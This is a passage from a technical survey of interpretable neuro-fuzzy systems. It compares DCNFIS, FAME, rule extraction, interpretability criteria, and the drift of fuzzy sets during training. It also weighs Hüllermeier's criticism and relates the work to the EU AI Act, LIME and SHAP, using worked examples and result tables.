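The first sum is the logarithm of the rule's firing strength for Gaussian membership functions with centres μᵢⱼ and widths set by βᵢⱼ. The rest is the rule's linear formula. The softmax function then turns all the class scores into probabilities.

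Yeganejou and colleagues compared it with ordinary versions of the same networks. This table gives the accuracy on test images for some of the larger ones:

| Images | Number of classes | Ordinary classifier | Fuzzy classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 100 | 78.5% | 77.5% |
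| ImageNet, new classifier on a trained network | 1,000 | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet, whole network trained from scratch | 1,000 | 67.9% | 75.2% |

On the three smaller datasets, the fuzzy classifier lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. Its large gain on ImageNet is less impressive than it looks, because the ordinary network was trained without dropout and does better with it. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Yeganejou and colleagues left it out of both networks because it had no version for the fuzzy classifier.

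The rules have the form "if feature 1 is M₁ and feature 2 is M₂ and …, then the class is coat", with a condition for every feature. Yeganejou and colleagues state that the translation into rules covers only the classifier's direct inputs, the outputs of the last convolutional layer. No one has a word for any of these features, so a reader who knows that feature 17 should be about 1 still doesn't know what a coat has to look like.

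The number 1 is not fixed either. Take a single feature x, with β = 1, and a rule for coats that says "x is about 1" and has a linear formula of zero. Its score is −½(x − 1)². A second rule says "x is about 5" and has the formula 12 − 4x, which gives

−½(x − 5)² + 12 − 4x = −½x² + x − ½ = −½(x − 1)²

The two rules give coats the same score for every image. DCNFIS adds the linear formula to the logarithm of the firing strength, so a change to the formula can offset any shift in the centre of a membership function. ANFIS multiplies the formula by the rule's share, so a change to the formula cannot offset the shift in this way.

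### Explaining a rule by an example

Yeganejou and colleagues used the rules to group the training images rather than presenting the rules as text. They assigned each image to the rule that fired most strongly for it, then took the medoid of each group, the image with the smallest total distance to the others. A saliency map shows which pixels of the medoid count for or against its class. The medoid and its map serve as the explanation for the whole class.

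For clothing, the maps for T-shirts and dresses differ mainly in a nearly vertical line that starts at the armpit. It runs to the hip for dresses but fades out around the middle of the torso for T-shirts, a difference a person can understand and check. The maps also revealed a mistake. Faint outlines of a long-sleeved top appeared in the maps for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. The researchers traced them to a routine step that subtracts the average training image from every picture. Half the classes in this data set are upper-body garments, so the average image contains the outline of a top. Leaving the step out raised test accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

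A single example can't represent a varied class, though. The category "T-shirt/top" includes sleeveless tops, but its medoid was a T-shirt with sleeves. Yeganejou and colleagues picked out 32 sleeveless tops, and the network classified 31 of them correctly, although they looked little like the medoid. The researchers suggested splitting such classes into several groups and left tests with users to future work.

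It is also unclear how much the fuzzy rules contribute, since one could draw the same kind of map by grouping images by the class an ordinary network assigns them and finding the medoids. The centres of the membership functions can move without changing any score, but moving them can change which rule fires most strongly for an image, and therefore which medoids are chosen.

### Rules about mixtures

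*FAME* (Gökmen, Güven and Kumbasar, 2025) gives each rule a single condition to keep it short. Its fuzzy additive model first forms a few weighted mixtures of the inputs, z₁, z₂ and so on. Each mixture has its own small Takagi-Sugeno system, with rules such as "if z₁ is low, then the output is 0.3z₁ + 0.1", and the model adds up the systems' outputs. The number of rules grows only in proportion to the number of mixtures.

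In the basic version, FAM, the trained fuzzy sets overlapped so much that several could have had the same label. FAME prevents this by fixing the distance between neighbouring centres at four times the width parameter of the Gaussian curve between them, so no more than two rules matter at once. Halfway between two centres, both terms hold to a degree of only 0.14, but each rule still has a weight of one half because the weighted average divides by the total.

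The mixtures are there because a sum of one-input systems can't represent inputs that depend on each other. For the "exactly one" function from the beginning, separate rules for x₁ and x₂ can do no better than a constant 0.5. With the mixture z = x₁ + x₂, three rules are enough:

- If z is about 0, then the output is 0.
- If z is about 1, then the output is 1.
- If z is about 2, then the output is 0.

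These are good rules because z has an obvious meaning, the number of inputs that are on, but training doesn't select for mixtures that are easy to name.

Gökmen and colleagues tested versions with and without mixtures on six prediction tasks. Each system had five rules, either for each input or mixture or, in the ordinary rule base, in total. The figures are root-mean-square errors on standardised data, multiplied by 100, so always predicting the average would score about 100. The FAME column with mixtures is for training that penalises large mixing weights:

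| Task | Inputs | Ordinary fuzzy rule base | FAME, original inputs | FAME, eight mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 65.7 |
| AIDS | 23 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 42.0 | 43.1 | 39.7 |
| Parkinson's motor score | 19 | 65.0 | 81.0 | 57.3 |
| White wine | 11 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 36.0 | 38.9 | 36.7 |

The mixtures improve results well beyond the variation between training runs only for Parkinson's disease. On the other five tasks, a designer could use the original inputs and lose little accuracy. Each rule for concrete would then have one condition, on the concrete's age or its water content. Such simple rules seem much more useful to a reader than a slightly lower error.

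The choice is harder for Parkinson's disease. Gökmen and colleagues argue that the mixing weights directly represent the importance of the inputs, but there are 152 of them (8 × 19). A neurologist who reads "if z₃ is low" has to check 19 weights to find out what is low. FAME keeps "low" distinct from "medium", but this helps her only if she knows what z₃ measures.

### A separate set of rules for the reader

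A neuro-fuzzy system for ships, published in September 2026, has both kinds of rule. Kalogeropoulos, Sovatzidi and Iakovidis (2026), in *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime*, wanted to detect early wear in the engines of a naval frigate, using simulated sensor data. Several ordinary network layers turn the measurements into a list of features u. A fuzzy classifier then computes the firing strength of each rule as

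exp(−‖Au + b‖)

where the matrix A and the vector b are different for each rule, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the resulting vector. This measures how close the whole list of features is to a learned pattern. Unlike a DCNFIS rule, it doesn't even have separate conditions for the separate features.

Given one worn and one healthy compressor, the classifier rates the worn one as more likely to be worn 99% of the time, and it does equally well for turbines. A support vector machine, which uses no fuzzy rules, matched both figures and did slightly better on a standard sonar data set, at 87% against 85%.

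The rules meant for people come from somewhere else. For each case, the program collects similar cases, records the network's answers and fits a small fuzzy decision tree to them. This is pedagogical extraction, much as in FUZZYTREPAN but limited to one neighbourhood, and it would work equally well on a network with no fuzzy classifier. For one worn compressor, it produced two rules:

- If the exhaust pressure is low, then the compressor is degraded.
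- If the exhaust pressure is medium and the compressor's outlet temperature is medium or high, then the compressor is degraded.

An engineer can understand these rules because they refer to gauges on the engine. But they describe the network's answers only for inputs near the one being explained, so all the reservations about extracted rules apply to them too. The program also prints a saliency score for each measurement. The highest score here, 0.72, belongs to the air pressure P2, which neither rule mentions. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested the tree on artificial data and found over 90% agreement between the inputs it chose and the three known to determine the class. In an engine, though, many measurements rise and fall together, so a tree can easily use one in place of another.

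Readers also need to know what values the words stand for. "Low" exhaust pressure is centred on 1.049 bar and "high" on 1.051 bar, a difference of about 0.2%. The program places the terms between the smallest and largest values among the similar cases, so a pressure that is "low" at one engine setting might be "high" at another.

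## When a person can read a fuzzy rule base

The two rules about the worn compressor are easy to follow, but a reader can't tell from them that "low" and "high" exhaust pressure differ by only 0.2%. A readable rule base needs a few short rules and fuzzy sets that mean roughly what their names suggest.

A set of eight rules for dyeing polyester comes close. An expert wrote them, and Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, reproduces them. They predict the colour yield, a measure of how strong the colour turns out, from the temperature, the time and the concentration of dye. Three of them are:

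- If the temperature is medium and the concentration is high, then the yield is high.
- If the temperature is medium, the time is low and the concentration is high, then the yield is medium.
- If the temperature is high and the concentration is high, then the yield is very high.

Readers can follow these rules without training and can also find problems in them. For a short bath at medium temperature with plenty of dye, one rule gives a high yield and another a medium one. None of the eight rules covers a medium temperature with a low concentration. Both problems would be much harder to spot among several hundred rules.

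### Complexity and meaning

Serge Guillaume's *Designing Fuzzy Inference Systems from Data* (2001) reviewed methods of learning fuzzy rules with an eye to interpretability. Ten years later, Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, sorted the measures that researchers had proposed by then. Some measures concern complexity and others meaning, and each kind can apply to the rules or to the partitions:

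| | Rules | Partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | number of rules, number of conditions | number of fuzzy sets, number of inputs |
| Meaning | consistency, number of rules that fire at once, transparent structure, cointension | coverage, normality, distinguishability, complementarity, closeness to sets the user has already accepted |

The complexity of a rule base can be measured by counting. The dyeing rule base has 8 rules, 21 conditions and 3 inputs. The right limit is less clear. In *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, Alonso, Castiello and Mencar allow at most nine fuzzy sets per variable, because short-term memory is limited, and consider three to five convenient. In *Interpretable Fuzzy Systems For Forward Osmosis Desalination*, Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2025) found recommended limits ranging from three to about seven conditions per rule.

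For partitions, normality means that each fuzzy set has at least one value that belongs to it fully. The iris clause about sepals 137.5 cm wide isn't normal, because no flower satisfies it to a degree above 0.5. Coverage means that every value belongs to at least one set, and Alonso and colleagues give 0.5 as the usual minimum degree. Mitra and Kuncheva's terms lack coverage, because the patient's enzyme value was neither low, medium nor high. Distinguishability means that neighbouring sets are far enough apart to deserve different names. Complementarity means that a value's degrees of membership add up to about 1.

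Coverage and distinguishability conflict, because moving two sets apart leaves the values between them poorly described. A common compromise is to let neighbouring sets cross at a membership degree of 0.5. Gaussian curves of equal width do this when their centres are about 2.35 standard deviations apart.

The criteria for the meaning of rules are harder to apply. Consistency requires rules with similar conditions to have similar conclusions, and two of the dyeing rules don't quite meet this requirement. It also helps if few rules fire at once, since a reader can then see which rule is responsible for an output. Alonso and colleagues also want the rules to obey the laws of logic. Readers expect "warm and warm" to mean the same as "warm", but if a room is warm to degree 0.6, computing "and" as a product gives 0.36, while using the minimum gives 0.6.

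Cointension is Zadeh's term for a match between a fuzzy set and the concept that has the same name. If a rule base has a fuzzy set called "high" temperature, the set should cover roughly the temperatures that a dyer would call high. Alonso and colleagues regard cointension as the essence of interpretability. It is also the hardest criterion to measure, because it depends on what people mean by a word. Gacto and colleagues noted that most studies used the counts, and that no measure of meaning was widely accepted.

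### How fast a full grid grows

A rule base that has a rule for every combination of terms is always complete, but it becomes too large to read as inputs are added. With m terms on each of n inputs, it has mⁿ rules. With three terms per input, three inputs give 27 rules and ten inputs give 59,049, each with ten conditions. At ten seconds per rule, reading all 59,049 once would take 164 hours, or about four working weeks.

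Leaving out conditions greatly reduces the number of rules needed. A rule with conditions on only two of the ten inputs applies to 6,561 cells of the grid, so nine such rules can cover all of it. This works if the other eight inputs don't matter.

If all of them do matter, a hierarchy can reduce the number of rules. Suppose a function of three inputs can be written as

f(x, y, z) = g(x, h(y, z))

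Then one small rule base can compute h and another can compute g. A chain of nine such blocks, with two inputs each and three terms per input, handles ten inputs with 81 rules. But a reader has to understand the intermediate quantities, such as h(y, z), and some functions don't split up in a way that gives these quantities a meaning.

In *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking*, Pickering and colleagues (2025) built a hierarchical fuzzy model to predict which ships their owners will soon scrap. A full grid for 15 inputs with three terms each would have had 14,348,907 rules. They grouped the inputs by subject, such as length, carrying capacity and propulsion, which reduced the total to 507 rules in seven blocks.

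### How training spoils the words

Small rule bases can become unreadable too, because training may move a fuzzy set away from the meaning of its name. Here is an invented example in which it has a good reason to do so. The speed of a fan should rise in a straight line from 30 at 10 °C to 70 at 30 °C. Two rules control it, and the output is their weighted average:

- If the temperature is low, then the fan speed is 34.
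- If the temperature is medium, then the fan speed is 66.

Both membership functions are Gaussian, exp(−(T − c)² / 50), with the centre c at 15 °C for "low" and 25 °C for "medium". For these fuzzy sets, 34 and 66 are about the best possible conclusions. As in Kolman and Margaliot's translation, the average of two such rules is a hyperbolic tangent:

speed = 50 + 16 tanh(0.2(T − 20))

This curve flattens at both ends, so it fits a straight line badly. Only its middle part is nearly straight. Training can reduce the error by stretching the curve until the fan uses nothing but that middle part, which it does by moving the centres together and the conclusions apart. With centres at 19.5 and 20.5 °C and conclusions of −50 and 150, the formula becomes

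speed = 50 + 100 tanh(0.02(T − 20))

| Temperature | Desired speed | Original rules | Rules after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 | 34.6 | 30.3 |
| 15 °C | 40 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| 20 °C | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 25 °C | 60 | 62.2 | 60.0 |
| 30 °C | 70 | 65.4 | 69.7 |

The trained rule base is far more accurate, but its rules are now "if the temperature is low, then the fan speed is −50" and "if the temperature is medium, then the fan speed is 150". No fan can run at either speed. At 20 °C both rules fire with a strength of 0.995, and the output is correct only because −50 and 150 average to 50.

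Researchers have several ways to measure such an overlap. The Jaccard index divides the area that lies under both curves by the area that lies under at least one. Before training, the curves share 32% of their areas, which gives 0.32 / (2 − 0.32) = 0.19. Afterwards they share 92%, which gives 0.85. A second measure is the highest degree to which any single value belongs to both sets. A third is the distance

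D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²)

where c₁ and c₂ are the centres and s₁ and s₂ the widths, on a scale where the input's whole range has length 1.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 0.19 | 0.85 |
| Highest shared degree | 0.61 | 0.995 |
| Distance D | 0.5 | 0.05 |

All three measures detect the problem here, though they can disagree when the widths differ.

### Keeping the fuzzy sets apart

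One remedy is to make overlap costly during training. José Valente de Oliveira proposed this in 1999, in *Semantic constraints for membership function optimization*. As Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, describe the method, training minimises

J + K₁J₁ + K₂J₂

where J is the prediction error, J₁ is a penalty for poor coverage and J₂ is a penalty for sets that are hard to tell apart. The designer chooses K₁ and K₂. If they are too small, the sets drift as before, and if they are too large, the predictions suffer.

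Another remedy is to simplify the rule base after training. Magne Setnes and colleagues used similarity measures for this in 1998. In the version that Alonso and colleagues outline, a program merges fuzzy sets that are nearly the same and removes those that apply almost fully to every value. It can then merge rules that have become alike.

Merging fuzzy sets works when they are duplicates, such as the two versions of "hot" that training a radial basis network can produce. In the fan example, merging "low" and "medium" would give the two rules the same condition, and averaging their conclusions would then give a speed of 50 at every temperature. The fan's speed depended on temperature only through the small difference between those sets. A Takagi-Sugeno rule with the formula 2T + 10 would give the speed exactly, but the words "low" and "medium" would no longer be needed.

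A program can also store the partition in a form that rules out some faults. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025) describe the corners of the three terms by the steps from one corner to the next. Every step is positive, so training cannot change the order of "low", "medium" and "high". Pickering and colleagues store six numbers per input and sort them, which produces terms whose degrees always add up to 1. With either method, training can still put "high" at an odd place in the range.

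The safest course is to leave the fuzzy sets untrained. To predict how much water passes through a desalination membrane, Khaled and colleagues let experts fix "low", "medium" and "high" and trained only the rules' conclusions. They used formulas from membrane science to combine several measurements into one difference in osmotic pressure, and built separate models for different types of membrane. This left each model with three inputs and at most 27 rules. The errors were comparable to those of rule bases whose fuzzy sets came from clustering the data. Much of this success was due to the formulas, and many problems have no such formulas. The sets are also so narrow that a value halfway between two centres belongs to each set to a degree of only 0.14, well below the usual minimum for coverage.

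Some designers want to adjust the experts' sets a little. For this case, Gacto and colleagues proposed an index that compares each trained set with the original. The index is the geometric mean of three scores, which measure how far the set has moved, how much its shape has changed and how much of its area it still shares with the original. One very poor score therefore lowers the index sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63.

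### Training for accuracy and readability in turn

Khaled and colleagues' *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, from February 2026, avoids the choice of K₁ and K₂. It extends the training of ANFIS, which alternates between least squares and gradient descent, by a third step. In each round, the program:

1. finds the rules' conclusions, which are constants, by least squares,
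2. moves the centres and widths slightly to reduce the prediction error,
3. moves only the centres so that the distance D between neighbouring sets gets closer to a target of about 0.5.

The membership functions are bell functions with b = 1, which have longer tails than Gaussian curves. Narrow sets are easier to tell apart, but they make Gaussian training unstable. In a test with 30 rules and an initial width of 0.0625, the Gaussian version reached an R² of −3.94 and the bell version 0.94. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.)

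The main experiment used nine data sets and five rules for each:

| Data set | ANFIS: R² | ANFIS: D | Three-step training: R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Bike hire, daily | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Bike hire, hourly | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Power plant output | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
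| Superconductors | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Steel industry energy use | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The three-step method reached a D of 0.50 on every data set and lost at most 0.02 in R² on all but airfoil noise. Ordinary ANFIS ended with neighbouring sets only 0.08 to 0.16 apart, so the drift in the fan example isn't rare.

Whether people could name the new sets is less certain. With five rules, each input has five fuzzy sets. If the centres stay within a range of length 1, as Khaled and colleagues intend, the four gaps between them average at most 0.25. A distance of 0.5 is then possible only if neighbouring sets also differ in width. With equal gaps, the widths must differ by 0.43. A set of width 0.48 between two sets of width 0.05 would still apply to degree 0.79 at the centres of both neighbours. Two sets with the same centre and widths of 0.1 and 0.6 would also be 0.5 apart by this measure,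 but a reader would call both "medium".

Khaled and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the error, with 500 different weights from 0.01 to 10, and got much worse predictions. But these weights are large, and smaller ones might have done better. On the power plant data, the squared error is about 0.003. For fuzzy sets like those of ordinary ANFIS, the penalty summed over the 16 neighbouring pairs would be about 2.4. Even the smallest weight would reduce that only to 0.024, roughly eight times the error.

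The study found that 50 rules were too many, because 50 fuzzy sets can't all be distinct and meaningful within one range. It concluded that the number of rules causes more trouble than the number of inputs, since the method handled the 81 inputs of the superconductor data well. That is true of the fuzzy sets, but each of the five rules for that data has 81 conditions, far more than any of the recommended limits. The study deliberately left the length of rules to other methods.

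### Hüllermeier's criticism and the replies

Hüllermeier, who works on both fuzzy logic and machine learning, doubts that these repairs are worth the trouble. He argues that fuzzy rule bases suit small models written by experts, but lose most of their advantages when learned from data.

Part of his argument is about the size of the rule base. A fuzzy rule describes only a small region of the input space, so describing a whole relationship takes many rules, and their number grows almost exponentially with the number of inputs. Deep networks can handle many inputs because they compute intermediate quantities in layers, which an ordinary rule base doesn't do.

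Hüllermeier describes a "myth of interpretability" and concludes that learned fuzzy models are "not at all more interpretable than any other type of model", and often less so. Learned fuzzy sets depend on a random sample and sometimes on its outliers, and training adjusts them for accuracy, so there may be no suitable word for them. It is also unclear what to show the user, because membership functions are technical and words alone hide what the program has learned. Someone who receives learned rules has to work out what they mean, whereas an expert who writes rules already knows.

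According to Alonso and colleagues, experts wrote most fuzzy rule bases until 1990, and everyone took their readability for granted. In the 1990s, researchers learned rules from data and produced accurate but very complicated models. Alonso and colleagues argue that readability depends on careful design. A designer can put readability first and then improve accuracy, start from an accurate model and simplify it, or search for models that do well on both.

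The fuzzy tree learner of December 2025 puts readability first. It uses the terms "low", "medium" and "high" for each input and adds one condition at a time, always choosing the one that best separates the classes. It also limits the number of rules. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues compared it with other methods on ten classification data sets:

| Method | Type of rules | Average accuracy | Rules | Conditions in total |
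|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree | fuzzy | 76.9% | 10.4 | 23.7 |
| Genetic algorithm | fuzzy | 76.9% | 7.1 | 15.9 |
| Rules learned by gradient descent | fuzzy | 81.1% | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| RIPPER | crisp | 76.9% | 16.0 | 31.4 |
| CART | crisp | 81.8% | 39.8 | 228.6 |
| C4.5 | crisp | 83.6% | 131.9 | 1,068.6 |

These figures are evidence against Hüllermeier's point about size, at least for data with up to 57 inputs. The fuzzy rules learned by gradient descent are nearly as accurate as CART's decision trees and have about an eighth as many conditions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CART, because the researchers pruned its trees only lightly, and more pruning might have made them smaller with little loss of accuracy.

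The objection about words is harder to answer. The fuzzy tree classified only 59.9% of cases correctly in one artificial data set when its terms were based on the distribution of each input. Moving the terms to where they separate the classes best raised this to 83.7%, and raised the average across all ten data sets from 76.9% to 79.7%. The adjusted terms keep their order, but "high" now begins wherever it helps the classifier, which is what Hüllermeier objected to.

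He suggests replacing flat rule bases with fuzzy pattern trees. These combine the inputs step by step, using a simple operation such as a fuzzy "and", "or" or average at each step. A pattern tree can handle more complex relationships, but its fuzzy sets still need understandable names.

### What people make of the rules

Most of these arguments rest on counts and formulas, and few researchers have asked readers. *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (2025) is an exception. It presents FuzzIC, a program that calculates a range of published criteria for a given rule base, and a user study that tested whether those criteria matter to people. Some criteria captured features that made rule bases significantly easier to interpret in practice, but others had less influence than expected. A designer who tries to satisfy every criterion may therefore give up accuracy for something readers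 hardly notice.

The shipbreaking project had particular readers in mind. Inspectors in the Netherlands want to contact shipowners before they send old ships to be broken up on beaches in South Asia, and they have to explain to a company why they have picked it. Earlier studies at the inspectorate had found a preference for short texts with simplified charts. Pickering and colleagues therefore show seven rules for each decision, one from each block of their hierarchy. For one ship, these include:

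- If the overall length is large and the length between perpendiculars is medium, then the length is low.
- If the gross tonnage is large, the carrying capacity is medium and the length is low, then the size is low.

The rules describe a long ship with a large tonnage as having "low length" and "low size." The partitions meet the usual criteria for coverage and distinguishability, and both rules are short. But a genetic algorithm chose the rules' conclusions to improve the predictions, and nothing required "low length" to mean a short ship, so the explanation would not be very convincing if an inspector gave it to a shipping company.

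The model also predicts poorly. In a typical year, 50 of 500 ships are scrapped. The fuzzy model flags 280 ships and finds 40 of the 50, while picking 280 ships at random would find 28. A random forest flags 36 ships and finds 29, but it would flag more if the inspectors lowered its threshold. Given one ship that is about to be scrapped and one that isn't, the random forest ranks them correctly 96% of the time, compared with 73% for the fuzzy model. With as many false alarms as the fuzzy model, the random forest would therefore find at least 46 of the 50. Pickering and colleagues present the choice between the models as a trade-off because the fuzzy model misses fewer ships, but that advantage depends on where the random forest's threshold is set.

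Readable rules did help the designers notice that, for ships with a certain type of propulsion, the model predicted that older ships were less likely to be scrapped. If they decide this is a mistake, they can find the rule responsible and change it, which is much harder in a random forest.

No inspector has tested the explanations. Pickering and colleagues write that interpretability is very difficult to measure without a user study, and they propose one in two parts. First, inspectors would try the display, with some deliberately wrong predictions mixed in to see whether they notice. Then one group would work with the tool and another without it, and the researchers would compare how quickly and accurately each group identifies high-risk ships.

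### Is fuzzy logic necessary, and what would be sufficient?

Alonso and colleagues call fuzzy logic "necessary yet not a sufficient requirement" for modelling perceptions, by which they mean judgements that people express in words, such as "the water is hot". They add that using fuzzy logic doesn't guarantee interpretability. Their claim that it is necessary is about modelling perceptions, so it doesn't imply that a model must be fuzzy to be interpretable.

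Contrary to the broader claim, rules can be readable without fuzzy sets. RIPPER's crisp rules are about as short as the fuzzy tree's and equally accurate. Pickering and colleagues also trained a small decision tree, which amounts to eight crisp rules with at most three conditions each. It ranks ships correctly 85% of the time, better than the fuzzy model, and a reader can check a condition such as "older than 203.5 months" without knowing any membership function. Defenders of fuzzy rules object that such a boundary is arbitrary, and that people don't think a ship becomes old overnight. This objection supports the narrower claim that rules need fuzzy sets, or something very similar, if they use the word "old" and treat age as a matter of degree.

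The fan at −50 and the long ship of low length show that fuzzy logic isn't enough to make a rule base readable. It is harder to say whether adding conditions would ever be enough. The rules about the ship are short and use well-formed fuzzy sets, so the usual conditions don't exclude them. Adding cointension would exclude them, but cointension requires that readers understand the words to mean what they mean in the model, which is most of what the conditions were supposed to ensure.

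Whether a person can read a fuzzy rule base also depends on what that person already knows. A colleague of the expert may need only the eight dyeing rules, because she knows which temperatures count as high in a dye bath. Someone who judges high temperatures by the weather would understand every word of the rules but predict the wrong colour.

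## How the demand for explainable AI relates to the earlier work

In the 1990s, most researchers who extracted rules intended them for experts, such as physicians or engineers deciding whether to rely on a network. Explanations now have to serve more people. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* distinguishes three audiences: those who design a model, those who use its output at work, and those it makes decisions about. For the ship model, these are the inspectorate's developers, its inspectors and the shipping companies. The developers want to know how the whole model behaves, while an inspector wants to understand one prediction well enough to defend it to a company.

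Researchers also want explanations so that they can check a system's other qualities. Fernandez, del Jesus and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Fuzzy Systems for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, list fairness, privacy, reliability and trust among the qualities that a system should have but that nobody can fully measure. If a system can explain its reasoning, people can at least check whether the reasoning is sound in these respects. An auditor looking for bias wants explanations to find reasons to reject a system's advice, whereas MYCIN's designers wanted them mainly so that physicians would accept the program's advice.

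### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turns part of this demand into law. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

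Article 86 lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must seriously affect the person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles prescribes a method or a minimum fidelity. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's "role in the procedure", which includes matters outside the model's workings, such as whether a bank clerk could overrule the computer. The "main elements" are closer to what rule extraction offers. A bank could use extracted rules to tell an applicant that two missed payments and a low income led to the refusal. But even if the rules give the same result as the model for that applicant,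 they may do so for a different reason, as the rules about age did for the drug dose.

### LIME and SHAP

Since 2016, two methods that score the inputs behind a single decision have become standard tools. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It works in four steps:

1. Create many variants of the case by changing its inputs.
2. Run the model on each variant.
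3. Fit a weighted sum of the inputs to the model's answers, giving the most influence to the variants closest to the original case.
4. Report the weights as the scores of the inputs.

This is pedagogical extraction on a small scale, with a weighted sum in place of rules.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output for some baseline. One way to calculate an input's share is to switch the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, note how much the output changes when that input is switched, and average this change over all possible orders.

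Take the fan network again. In a room at 25 °C and 70% humidity the fan runs at 86.3, and the baseline can be a room at 20 °C and 50%:

| Fan speed | 50% humidity | 70% humidity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 37.5 | 82.9 |
| 25 °C | 57.0 | 86.3 |

Switching the temperature first adds 19.5, while switching it after the humidity adds only 3.3 (before rounding). The temperature's score is the average of the two, 11.4. The humidity's score, calculated the same way, is 37.4. The two scores add up to 48.8, exactly the difference between the two rooms. With 15 inputs there are 32,768 combinations to run, so programs usually use shortcuts or run only a sample. They also usually replace a "switched off" input with values from other cases in the data, instead of using a single baseline.

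LIME can give a different result from SHAP for the same room. At 70% humidity, the fan runs at 86.4 at 24 °C and 85.9 at 26 °C. If LIME uses only variants within about a degree of the room, it will find that each extra degree lowers the speed by about 0.3. Temperature then counts against a fast fan in LIME but in favour of one in SHAP. Neither calculation is wrong, because LIME describes the effect of a small change, while SHAP compares the room with a cooler and drier one. But the sign of LIME's score also depends on the range of the variants. With temperatures spread evenly from 10 to 40 °C, the same fit would give an increase of about 0.9 per degree.

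Scores also don't show how the inputs work together. In the "exactly one" network, the output is 0.01 both when the two inputs are off (the baseline) and when they are both on (the case being explained). Whichever input is switched on first raises the output by 0.98, and the other lowers it by 0.98, so each input's average effect over the two orders is zero. A user would conclude that neither input matters, although changing either one would reverse the answer. The rule "the output is high if exactly one input is 1" avoids this mistake. El Mekkaoui and colleagues say more generally that most methods of this kind find the important features but not the relationships between them.

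SHAP remained a standard choice at the end of 2025, even among people who work with fuzzy rules. FuzRED uses it to select the features that its rules include. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* discusses several ways of measuring feature importance. One tends to favour inputs with many different values, and another is slow and unreliable when inputs are strongly correlated. The researchers chose SHAP because it works on any model, has useful mathematical properties and agrees better with human intuition. Although researchers in the 1990s had offered fuzzy rules as explanations of other models, this team applied SHAP to its own fuzzy rule base because the rules, taken together, did not show which inputs matter most.

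### Did the 1990s ask the same question?

The four measures of quality from the 1995 survey all have counterparts today:

| Measure in 1995 | How researchers tested it | What researchers look for now |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers on new cases | the same |
| Fidelity | agreement with the network's answers | the same, and also whether an explanation reflects the model's actual calculation |
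| Consistency | agreement between rules from different training runs | similar explanations in repeated runs and for similar cases |
| Comprehensibility | number of rules and conditions | the same counts, and occasionally tests with readers |

Much of the older vocabulary also has modern equivalents. El Mekkaoui and colleagues match pedagogical methods with today's model-agnostic methods, which work on any model, and decompositional methods with model-specific ones. Some words have changed meaning, though. In rule extraction, completeness is the share of cases that the rules cover, but for SHAP it means the scores add up to the difference they are supposed to explain.

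Scoring inputs also dates back to at least 1990, when, according to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, Baba, Enbutu and Yoda proposed a "causal index" for neural networks. It multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the results. For the fan, temperature gets 0.44 × 60 − 0.22 × 30 = 19.8 per degree, and humidity gets 0.11 × 60 + 0.22 × 30 = 13.2 per percentage point. The index ignores the curves inside the hidden units, so it is the same for every room and can't show that extra warmth slows the fan slightly at 25 °C and 70% humidity. SHAP and LIME are better in this respect because they use the network's actual outputs. But in the "exactly one" network, the index for each input is 10 × 1 + 10 × (−1) = 0, so the 1990 method gives the same misleading zeros as a method from 2017.

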